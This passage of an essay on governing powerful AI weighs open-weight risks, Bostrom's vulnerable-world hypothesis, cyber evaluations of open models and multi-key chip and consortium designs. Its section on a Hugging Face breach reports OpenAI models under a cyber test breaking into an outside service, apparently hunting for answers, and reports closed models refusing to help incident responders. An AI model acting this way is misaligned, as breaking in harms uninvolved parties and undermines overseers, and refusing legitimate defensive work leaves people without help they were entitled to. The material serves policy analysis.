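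On 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. In their tests, K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot then released the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. If testers later find a more dangerous ability, Moonshot can stop offering K3 on its own servers but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. K3's licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, but those terms don't cover internal use, and a criminal gang would ignore them.

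Updates to open-weight models are voluntary too. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes Guillaume Princen of Anthropic, who says that these models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Agentic AI Foundation, answers that when everyone can see a model's flaws, people can also fix them. Both may be right, but about different users. A hospital will probably install the corrected version, while someone who finds the flaw useful will keep the old one.

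Wide access to AI also makes it harder to find somebody to hold liable for harm. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, describes the European rules in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, commercial suppliers of software are liable for harm from a defect even if they were not at fault, and anyone who substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A patient harmed by a faulty medical assistant built on an open model could therefore sue the firm that sold it, but probably not a volunteer who posted the altered model online for free. The EU's AI Act gives someone who modifies a model the duties of a developer only if the change is significant. Gomes points out that the most dangerous changes need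 too little computing to count as significant.

Distributed training weakens limits that depend on finding large data centres. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, the largest that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would take about five years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. A hundred such clusters at different addresses, training one model together, would take 18 days. If slow connections cut their useful output by three quarters, they would take about ten weeks. The run would still be illegal, but satellite images would show no large building, and inspectors would have to trace a hundred owners in perhaps thirty countries.

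The chips would cost about $50 million, so hobbyists are unlikely to try this. Distributed runs are also still tiny next to frontier runs, so a regulator that only wants to watch the frontier has little reason to worry yet. An authority that sets a limit as low as MIRI's has more reason to worry, because Covenant AI's run already reached almost half of that limit.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

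A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that, as far as anyone knows, only states have ever had nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, and they could hardly have removed all the glass and batteries from the world. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today.

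Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, but nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least 15 per cent of humanity dead, or world output more than halved for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom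 leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Open weights matter here if a model could give individuals that much destructive power. But Bostrom also describes technologies that tempt powerful actors to risk disaster. One of his examples is a race to superintelligence in which the leading developer launches an unsafe system because it fears a less careful rival will overtake it. A few closed laboratories could cause that disaster even if nobody else owned a model.

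Bostrom considers four ways to reduce this risk. Stopping all invention would be a catastrophe, though people can delay the most dangerous research and speed up protective technology. Changing people's motives would help surprisingly little. He thinks halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many attackers it would take, and halving the number who are willing changes it by less than a third of one order of magnitude.

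That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings, and officers intervene if someone seems to be preparing an attack. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1 per cent of world output. Yet one country that refused to monitor its citizens could still be the source of a pandemic that killed billions, so a global body would need the power to make it comply. Since nobody could build such a system within days of a dangerous discovery, he also considers building it in advance and leaving most of it unused.

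Bostrom admits that such a surveillance system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a "single point of failure" if a bad ideology or interest group captured it. As a partial answer, he suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic. He reaches no overall verdict, and a commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of his paper, complains that people often misread him on this point. He argues only that surveillance on that scale would be necessary if a sufficiently destructive technology became easy to use.

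He would also accept smaller measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own synthesis machines. Hosted AI already works rather like this, whereas publishing a model's weights is more like giving everyone a machine.

In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, Buterin argued that a body strong enough to stop superintelligence would have to resist companies that could make trillions of dollars and countries that might take over the world. Once it existed, people would try to seize it for their own causes, perhaps to ban genetic enhancement or halt economic growth. He suggested imagining a random major government in charge, since people find a world authority easier to accept when they picture their own government running it.

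### A million holders or one authority

Bostrom notes that when many people can each take an action alone, the chance that somebody takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. If n people hold a model, and each independently causes a catastrophe with probability p:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a million holders and a probability of one in a million each, the chance is about 63 per cent. Now suppose that there is a single authority, and that each year someone has a 1 per cent chance of seizing it. Over 50 years:

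chance of at least one seizure = 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39 per cent

All these inputs are invented, and 63 against 39 is no victory for the authority. The holders' one in a million covers the whole period, whereas the authority's 1 per cent recurs every year. If one in a million were also a yearly figure, a catastrophe within 50 years would be practically certain. For the two risks to be equal, each of the million holders would need a yearly probability of about one in a hundred million:

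| Yearly risk from each of a million holders | Yearly risk of seizure that matches it | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 39% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 10% | over 99% |

Nobody can measure probabilities as small as those in the left-hand column. Someone who estimates one in ten billion will reach the opposite conclusion about open weights from someone who estimates one in ten million, and no available data could show which estimate is closer.

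Both formulas also assume independence, which is doubtful. A million holders of one model share its abilities, so if it is useless for causing a catastrophe, it is useless to all of them. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the model is useless, and a 1 per cent chance that each holder has a one in 10,000 probability of causing a catastrophe. The average is still one in a million per holder, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the holders' risks were independent. The authority's risks from year to year aren't independent either. If it survives its first decade, its checks may be sound, but better AI could also make the authority easier to seize.

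The harm could also vary widely. A catastrophe caused by one holder of AI might be a month without hospital computers or a pandemic that kills billions. A seizure of power might collapse within a week, as Kapp's did, or become permanent. If only one seizure in ten were permanent, the risk of a permanent one within 50 years would be about 5 per cent.

Defence changes the first result even more. If defenders stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, the 63 per cent would fall to about 1 per cent. People can also recover from a limited attack and fix the weakness that allowed it. That is a good reason to prefer many small risks to one that can't be undone. This argument fails if a single attack could be as irreversible as a permanent dictatorship.

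The two risks can also exist together, although the formulas make them look like alternatives. An authority founded now couldn't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. If it did nothing to reduce the risk from the people who hold them, the chance that at least one of the two dangers happened would be about 78 per cent with the original numbers.

### What open models can do now

AISI measured how far two open-weight models trail closed ones at cyberattacks. It began with 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others needing an expert with ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, including Claude Opus 4.6. NIST, a US government agency, found the same in its *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*.

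AISI then tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. Overall, it puts the delay at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. But the gap may not be closing steadily. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a later Epoch AI figure of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

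One long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could make about 12 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek was clearly the weakest of these models, but an attacker who targets thousands of badly protected companies may care more about price than capability.

In joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models at turning known software flaws into working attacks (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

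Closed models have since become more capable. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a simulated network that it had spent five months designing, building and securing (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

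If open models continued to trail closed ones by four to seven months, anyone could download a model with similar abilities by about the middle of 2027. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the closed models' recent jumps.

These tests measure ability, and there is much less evidence of actual misuse. In October 2026 researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thought this was when AI's cyber risks began to materialise (Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). He also saw signs that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. Closed models can find such flaws too, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

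The evidence on biology is harder to interpret. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that the best models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. NIST found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. Neither finding shows that an unskilled person with a model could make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practice. Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese cult with trained scientists, released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but caused no known deaths, because its strain was harmless. A model that is good at troubleshooting could reduce the need for practice, but nobody can safely test that by having volunteers try to make a real weapon. The danger is therefore better established for cyberattacks,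 which testers can watch a model carry out in simulation.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models from a closed laboratory, OpenAI, broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI (2026), they were taking a test of cyber ability, with their usual refusals reduced for the purpose, and were apparently looking for the answers. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so keeping its weights secret had not contained it.

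Hugging Face's staff stopped the intrusion before they knew who was responsible. Closed models refused to help with the analysis, which Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes to guardrails that "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, and it helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. Running the model themselves also meant they did not have to send the stolen credentials in those records outside the company.

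Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Fortune that open models had let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, concluded that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its disclosure is more careful than either man's comments. It states that the episode is no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an emergency.

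OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work. Programmes like this could solve much of the problem without open weights, if defenders can join before they need access. Defenders would still depend on OpenAI's decision about whom to trust.

Central control also helped OpenAI respond to the attack. Once it had traced the attack to its own models, it deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted access to it. The company began notifying the owners of other services whose accounts the models had used. If the attacker had been an open model on rented servers, the hosting company could have shut those servers down, but anyone with a copy could have started the model again elsewhere.

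### When restriction moves the risk

Gomes argues that restricting open weights can make people less safe. If people can't get a model openly, he expects some to use unapproved tools, others to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others to turn to suppliers not bound by Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the processors AI needs, so for many governments a downloaded model is one of the few ways to run AI within their own borders.

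He supports this with evidence that people evade other restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent said they knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. But this evidence doesn't show how many people would evade a ban on open weights, or who they would be.

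The effect of a ban depends on who evades it. If a ban cut the number of holders from a million to 50,000, and those left were no more dangerous than the rest, the 63 per cent in the first calculation would fall to about 5 per cent. If everyone likely to cause a catastrophe was among the 50,000, the ban would not reduce the risk, and it would take the model away from 950,000 harmless users, some of whom might have used it for defence. Careless users will probably give up the model more readily than determined attackers, so the actual effect should lie somewhere between these two cases.

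Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities. He would build much of the control into AI chips, which could keep tamper-proof records of large training runs. He concedes that chips already in use would lack these controls for years, and that governments could use the controls to suppress competitors or legitimate research.

### Whether defence can keep up

Buterin would rather make attacks fail than stop people from owning the tools. In the interview with Wiblin, he imagines a plague that kills 45 per cent of the people it infects and that each patient passes to 18 others. To stop it spreading, people would have to prevent more than 17 of every 18 infections, or about 94 per cent. No single measure is likely to do that, but three independent measures that each prevented 62 per cent would be just enough. He proposes air filters, quick vaccines and early warning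 from waste water, and thinks many such measures need "zero authoritarianism and maybe at most $5 billion of government money".

He also complains that governments have neglected these measures since Covid. That is a problem for anyone who relies on them, because if governments won't pay for them just after a pandemic, it's not obvious when they will. If each round of infection took a week, one case of his imagined plague could lead to 1.9 million new cases in the fifth week. A vaccine would come far too late, so the filters and the warning system would have to be in place beforehand.

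MIRI's researchers think that some attacks will get past any defence. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, while defenders have to cover them all, and an AI much more capable than humans could find weaknesses that nobody had thought of. On this view, people can't prepare for superintelligence by building better defences, because they don't know what they would be defending against, so they have to prevent anyone from building it until they know how to make it safe. Bostrom argues more narrowly that developing protective technology first is worthwhile but doesn't solve the problem if attackers keep the advantage even once both sides have the best technology possible.

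Some historical evidence supports each side. The interview's introduction mentions the Mohists of ancient China, who helped cities build better walls. The walls reduced the toll of invasions until attackers improved their siege weapons.

Buterin's approach looks most promising in computer security. A company can send a software fix to millions of machines in a day, whereas no one can make people's bodies resistant to a disease that quickly. Defenders with access to the best closed models also have several months to find and fix flaws before open models can find them. That is enough time for a browser maker, but perhaps not for a hospital whose scanners run on old software. If a future model could design a disease, or was itself the attacker, a head start of a few months might help very little.

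The delay helps defenders only if they get the strongest models before attackers do. So even a strategy built on defence may need someone to hold back a dangerous model for a time and decide who counts as a defender.

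## Designs that split the power to decide

Several bodies could share the power to hold back a dangerous model. International organizations could each hold a key to the same machines, or rival states could form a consortium with weighted votes. Other designs give agencies overlapping powers, leave most decisions to local institutions, or put some AI in public ownership.

### A weekly signature for the world's AI chips

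Vitalik Buterin would accept a way to pause most of the world's industrial AI hardware if he became convinced that legal liability was too weak. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025), a translation of his d/acc essay, describes one possible design, in which manufacturers would build a trusted chip into every industrial AI machine. The machine would keep running only if it received signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would not be tied to a device, so a signature for one machine would work for all. If one body refused to sign, every data centre would stop. Laptops would not have the chip, so people could keep running AI on them.

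He wants the world to be able to cut its computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment, "to buy more time for humanity to prepare", as BeInCrypto quotes him. He thinks a year of emergency effort could easily achieve as much as a century of complacent work. The pause would be easy to undo, because the three bodies would only have to start signing again.

Buterin would make the signatures valid for all machines or none because he considers armed forces the most likely cause of a catastrophe with superintelligence. Governments usually exempt their own forces from safety laws, but with a shared signature, nobody could conveniently stop the companies and leave the army's data centres running. It would also rule out other selective enforcement.

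He expects a limit on hardware to last longer than one based on the cost of training. California's SB-1047 bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but DeepSeek soon reported training V3 for about $6 million. He also hopes that the nuisance of getting a weekly signature will discourage anyone from extending the system to home computers.

The drawback is that the key holders can't stop one reckless laboratory without also stopping the hospitals and banks that use the same kind of machine. They would hesitate to do that on uncertain evidence, and the laboratory could count on their hesitation.

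### How many keys?

Suppose each of the three bodies wrongly withholds its signature 5 per cent of the time, because of a mistake, a quarrel or a technical fault, and that these failures are independent. If all three must sign:

chance of a wrongful stop = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent

If any two signatures are enough, the machines stop only when at least two bodies withhold:

chance of a wrongful stop = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent

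Now suppose the world needs a halt, and there is a 20 per cent chance for each body that someone has captured it and makes it sign regardless. Honest bodies refuse. If all three must sign, the halt fails only when all three are captured:

chance that the halt fails = 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent

If two signatures are enough, two captured bodies can keep the machines running:

chance that the halt fails = 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10 per cent

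With three keys, designers therefore have to choose between frequent accidents and weak protection. More keys make the choice easier:

| Signatures needed | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance that a needed halt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 10% |
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 0.03% |

Requiring signatures from four of five bodies is better than requiring them from every one of three. One body can mistakenly withhold its signature without blocking a decision, and an attacker has to capture four bodies instead of three.

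Weekly signing makes wrongful stops a bigger problem than the table suggests. If the 5 per cent applied to each week, a system that needed all three signatures would be down for about seven weeks a year. Limiting wrongful stops to one every ten years would require each body to wrongly withhold its signature no more than about once in 30 years. If each weekly signature were instead valid for four weeks, the bodies would have time to correct a mistake, but the machines would also keep running for up to four weeks after a deliberate refusal.

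The strongest objection is that the key holders may not be independent. International bodies share many members and often their largest funder, and the United States got José Bustani dismissed from the chemical weapons inspectorate in a single vote. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that one government, or two acting together, controls every key holder. A needed halt would then fail about 6 per cent of the time, whether the rule required three of three keys or four of five. Adding keys would barely reduce that figure. Finding a key holder that did not depend on the same governments would help more, but Buterin doesn't say which bodies he has in mind.

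Someone could also capture a body to make it refuse approval. In the old Polish-Lithuanian parliament, a single deputy could end a session and void everything it had passed, and neighbouring powers paid deputies to do this to prevent reforms. If every signature is necessary, a country that controls one key can threaten each week to withhold its signature unless it gets concessions. Carrying out the threat would shut down its own data centres too, which should restrain the United States or China but might not restrain a country with little AI to lose.

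### Chips that rivals could both trust

Sharing the keys to a system among countries protects nobody if the country that designed it has left itself a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has done and restrict what it does next. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and they expect governments to suspect similar deliberate weaknesses in a chip.

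One solution is for two rival blocs to each design and make a security processor to the same specification. Everything passes through both processors, and the chip shuts down if their outputs differ. Each bloc could also make its own tamper-proof casing, with one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think doubling the security might raise its cost from 5 to 10 per cent, but they don't think this would rule out the plan.

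Countries outside the two blocs could trust such a chip too, provided the blocs didn't collude. Kenya, for example, could rely on the American and Chinese processors to expose each other's back doors. But if Washington and Beijing agreed to leave the same weakness in both processors, the chip would not protect Kenya. A two-member council would be open to the same collusion.

An international body would also have to oversee chip factories and keep a register of relevant chips and data centres. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for cheating and report it. They think the system could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. They accept that criminals might still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but they don't think this would stop the system from governing the most powerful models.

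Hidden chips without locks would matter most during a pause. If the pause cut the world's computing power by 99 per cent, a government that had secretly kept half a per cent of the original total running would own half of what was left. Its share would be in one place, while the rest would mostly be scattered across home computers.

Good locks will also take time to develop. If Anyone Builds It's *article v chip consolidation* estimates two to five years, assuming that states attack the locks covertly and would face serious consequences if caught. Fear of discovery wouldn't deter a great power that openly removed the locks from its own chips. Other states could refuse to sell it new chips or the machines for making them, but they couldn't stop it from using the chips it already had. The keys can therefore restrain a great power only while it still wants to stay in the agreement or needs the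 others' help.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

A consortium can give its strongest member more votes to keep it in, while still requiring it to win some support from the others. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology to build the network alone but preferred a joint one, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War and partly to stop the telephone company AT&T from owning the system. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

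Members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the satellites. The United States began with 60.1 per cent, and the agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent, so it could block anything. But for fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed 12.5 percentage points of other members' votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them, so it needed at least some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days, 8.5 points became enough for decisions on matters such as budgets and launches, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice the members agreed unanimously on most things.

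The allies accepted American control of Intelsat partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate it. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of votes at 40 per cent. The American company that had run the network stopped doing so by the end of the decade. Members also got a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which let them depend less on Intelsat without leaving it. National systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its members privatised it in 2001.

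The strongest member gave up control on schedule, which is encouraging. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and armed forces had their own satellites for secret communications. A country that led in AI might expect its lead to grow, which would give it much less reason to keep a promise to renegotiate.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note that its author doesn't plan to pursue, applies the model to a joint project. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would own 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would together own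 15 per cent. Companies and other countries could buy another 23 per cent, and the project would reserve the remaining 10 per cent for all countries that obeyed its rules.

Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could make most decisions alone. Forethought wants other countries to have meaningful influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. Major decisions would include choosing the company, setting limits on the AI's instructions, deploying a model and releasing its weights. They would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States alone, or any four allies together, could therefore block a major decision.

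The allies' veto could depend on the rule about founders. Companies that bought shares would get no votes. If they bought the entire 23 per cent, and the project counted only the other shares, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, enough to pass the two-thirds test without any ally. The draft treaty attached to the proposal mentions only the two-thirds share of votes and leaves out the founders' separate agreement, so adopting it as written could leave the allies with no veto.

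Forethought also suggests physical checks in case the United States tried to take over the project after it had built AGI. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, which is a kind of multi-signature control. But to run the model, the founders would have to decrypt the weights in some protected form, and troops who seized an American data centre while the model was running might be able to copy it or disable the kill switch.

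Enforcement is one of the major decisions, so the United States could veto any action against itself. Its allies' best protection would be their role in the chip industry. The Netherlands, for example, could stop ASML from supplying parts or maintenance for its chip-making machines. Forethought accepts that the United States might no longer depend on its allies once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. It also leaves open whether anyone could enforce the agreement after one member gained a decisive advantage, which is the strongest objection to the plan. The promised permanent agreement would be due within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner, when the allies might be least able to insist on it.

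The plan would probably still constrain an American president more than a purely national project would. Foreign governments would have people inside the project who might notice an attempted takeover, and the president would have to break a treaty openly. Countries outside the founding group would gain much less. According to a *lit review of some international organisations*, developing countries opposed weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s, and they would have similar grounds to object to this plan.

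### Several bodies with overlapping jobs

States could also spread the work among separate organisations, with one setting standards, another recording incidents and others supervising particular uses of AI. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked to trade, climate and other international agreements for evidence on whether this works better than one central body. They found advantages to both approaches and concluded that the details of the design matter most.

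Separate bodies can often begin sooner because fewer governments have to agree. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26 per cent cut in tariffs in eight months, while the 125 parties to the trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. Smaller agreements can also attract states that would reject a complete package, whereas a central body usually has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left.

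Overlapping bodies also limit the damage when one of them fails, because states can abandon it and keep the others. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". A single AI agency that loses its independence or becomes useless may still block better alternatives.

The evidence on capture is less clear. Lobbying one central agency costs less than lobbying several bodies. But powerful governments and companies can afford to send representatives to every meeting of every body, while small countries and charities can't. Separate bodies must also compete for the same few AI experts, and they sometimes work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons from 1987, although these gases strongly warm the climate. Its members took almost three decades to agree to phase them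 down.

The most serious drawback is forum shopping, when states or companies choose the body that suits them. Developed countries didn't want a UN trade body, UNCTAD, to deal with intellectual property, so they moved the subject to another UN agency and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. Governments can also please voters by taking a problem to a forum with no power to act on it. Forum shopping sometimes helps weaker parties too. When talks on landmines stalled in the 1990s, campaigners and friendly governments negotiated a ban elsewhere, though the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

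Whether overlap makes people safer depends on how many approvals a developer needs. Suppose three bodies wrongly approve a dangerous model with probabilities of 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and their mistakes are independent:

- If the developer needs approval from all three, the model gets through 1 per cent of the time.
- If the developer may choose one body, it will choose the weakest, and the model gets through 50 per cent of the time.
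- If the developer can apply to each in turn until one says yes, the model gets through 64 per cent of the time.

A network of bodies can therefore be much stricter than a single agency or much weaker, even with the same people working in it.

Shipping shows how states can limit this problem. Owners have long registered ships in countries with low taxes and lax rules. Since the 1980s, groups of countries have inspected foreign ships in their own ports and detained unsafe ones. A country could similarly test any AI service sold to its citizens rather than rely on its approval elsewhere. This would work for hosted models, but people could still download open weights from abroad, and a company would not have to submit a model it used only internally.

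In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings Institution, 2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues are more confident about overlapping bodies. They consider a single global agency premature because AI changes quickly and no government or organisation understands enough of it. They prefer a "network of networks", in which duplicated efforts serve as experiments and the failure of one doesn't stop the rest. Their example is the internet, which has no central governing body. A group of organisations, including ICANN, which manages domain names and became independent of the US government, sets its technical standards with little government involvement.

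The internet is an encouraging precedent for shared technical standards but a poor one for limits on dangerous AI. Companies follow internet standards because they can't connect to anyone otherwise, but a company that ignores an AI safety standard may save money and get ahead of its competitors. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that AI raises far broader questions than the internet's technical rules do, and that the internet spread harmful information and needed security added later. They also think no broad agreement on military AI is possible without the United States and China. If those two refuse, a large network of other bodies can't compel them, and its many meetings may make it harder to see that nobody is restraining the two largest AI powers.

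### Local freedom under central limits

If some decisions need a central body and others don't, somebody has to work out which are which. Alex Chalmers tries to do this in the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, and Belshaw calls the result "bounded decentralisation".

Chalmers criticises activists who want affected communities to own and govern AI. He asks who would count as the community and doubts that people who attend consultations represent everyone else. Small community models would still need computing power, common standards and someone to settle disputes, and communities couldn't provide all this by voluntary agreement.

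He prefers the approach of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people share fisheries, forests and water. She found that many of these arrangements failed, but some lasted for centuries. In those that lasted, the people who used the resource made the rules and bore the consequences, and they noticed cheating while doing their ordinary work. Several mechanisms for monitoring and enforcement overlapped, so one could fail without the rest collapsing. Around Valencia in Spain, local associations of farmers divide the water in each canal. A higher tribunal, which has met outside the cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries, resolves disputes between them.

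Applied to AI, this would let cancer doctors decide how to use AI in cancer medicine, since they learn its strengths and faults by working with it. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify clinics that used unsafe tools, an insurer could charge those clinics more, and a hospital could decline to buy the tools. None of them would need a new law or a world agency. States, alone or together, would handle the few problems that local bodies can't, such as securing frontier model weights and setting limits on dangerous capabilities.

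A reader of the essay reasonably objected that taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars might call them unsafe because they feared for their jobs, whereas farmers who share a canal want both to use the water and to keep it flowing. The drivers would then be capturing the rules much as an industry does. Insurers could provide some balance, because they pay for accidents and would want to compare the accident records of human drivers and machines. But passengers would still need a way to overrule the drivers.

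As Chalmers concedes, local bodies can't undo the concentration of frontier development, and they have no power over a model that a laboratory never sells. The central limit would have to cover that model, so the question of who controls the central body remains.

### Who draws the line

A treaty can leave small-scale AI free by regulating only what lies above a threshold. How much freedom that leaves varies greatly between proposals. The MIRI draft would let people use existing models and train small ones, but a site with 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would reach the draft's ceiling in about seven hours. The same site would take more than nine months to reach Forethought's proposed threshold of 10^27 FLOP, which would let universities and most companies train nearly anything they could afford.

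If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would fit under the MIRI ceiling in a little over six years, so somebody will have to decide whether to adjust the limits. The people who profit from that decision shouldn't make it. Forethought's proposal lets the joint project adjust its own threshold and doesn't list such adjustments among the major decisions, so it seems the United States could use its 52 per cent to lower the threshold and restrict the project's competitors without any ally's vote.

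One remedy is to make some powers harder to change than others. Aarne and Petrie discuss a baseline set of rules for their chips that would serve as a fallback and a bill of rights. Such a baseline might forbid any control over home computers and guarantee that hospitals could keep running approved models during a dispute. Governments could, for example, require three of five keys for a short pause but all five to change the baseline. It would also have to be technically impossible to override the baseline with the keys, because a written promise might not last long in an emergency.

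### Publicly owned AI

A national or regional government can also build AI as a public service without waiting for a treaty, as the Swiss consortium behind Apertus has done. Other governments let researchers use public computers but don't produce a national model. This helps people who can't afford to train a model, although a committee still has to decide which projects can use the computers.

A published public model gives people a good deal of independence. Parliament can question the officials responsible, outsiders can study what the developers did, and users can keep the weights if the government cuts the budget. It also gives hospitals and schools an alternative when a company raises its prices. Like the BBC, it can compete with private providers without replacing them.

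The usual objection is cost. Apertus took about a hundredth of the computing power that xAI used for Grok 4, and a government would have to spend heavily every year just to stay that close. The gap may not matter for translation, teaching or public records, where an older model can still do the job well, but it matters a great deal for restraining the owner of the strongest AI. A central limit on computing power could also block this approach, since Apertus took six times what the MIRI draft would allow, and a successor of the same size would need an exemption.

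Governments could instead own part of a frontier project, but a share of the profits doesn't by itself give them control. Forethought's plan reserves a 10 per cent share for countries that obey the rules, with half divided equally and half according to population. If every country qualified, Brazil would receive about 0.16 per cent. On profits of $1 trillion a year, that would be $1.6 billion, or roughly $7 for each Brazilian. To get votes and a larger share, Brazil would have to invest as a member.

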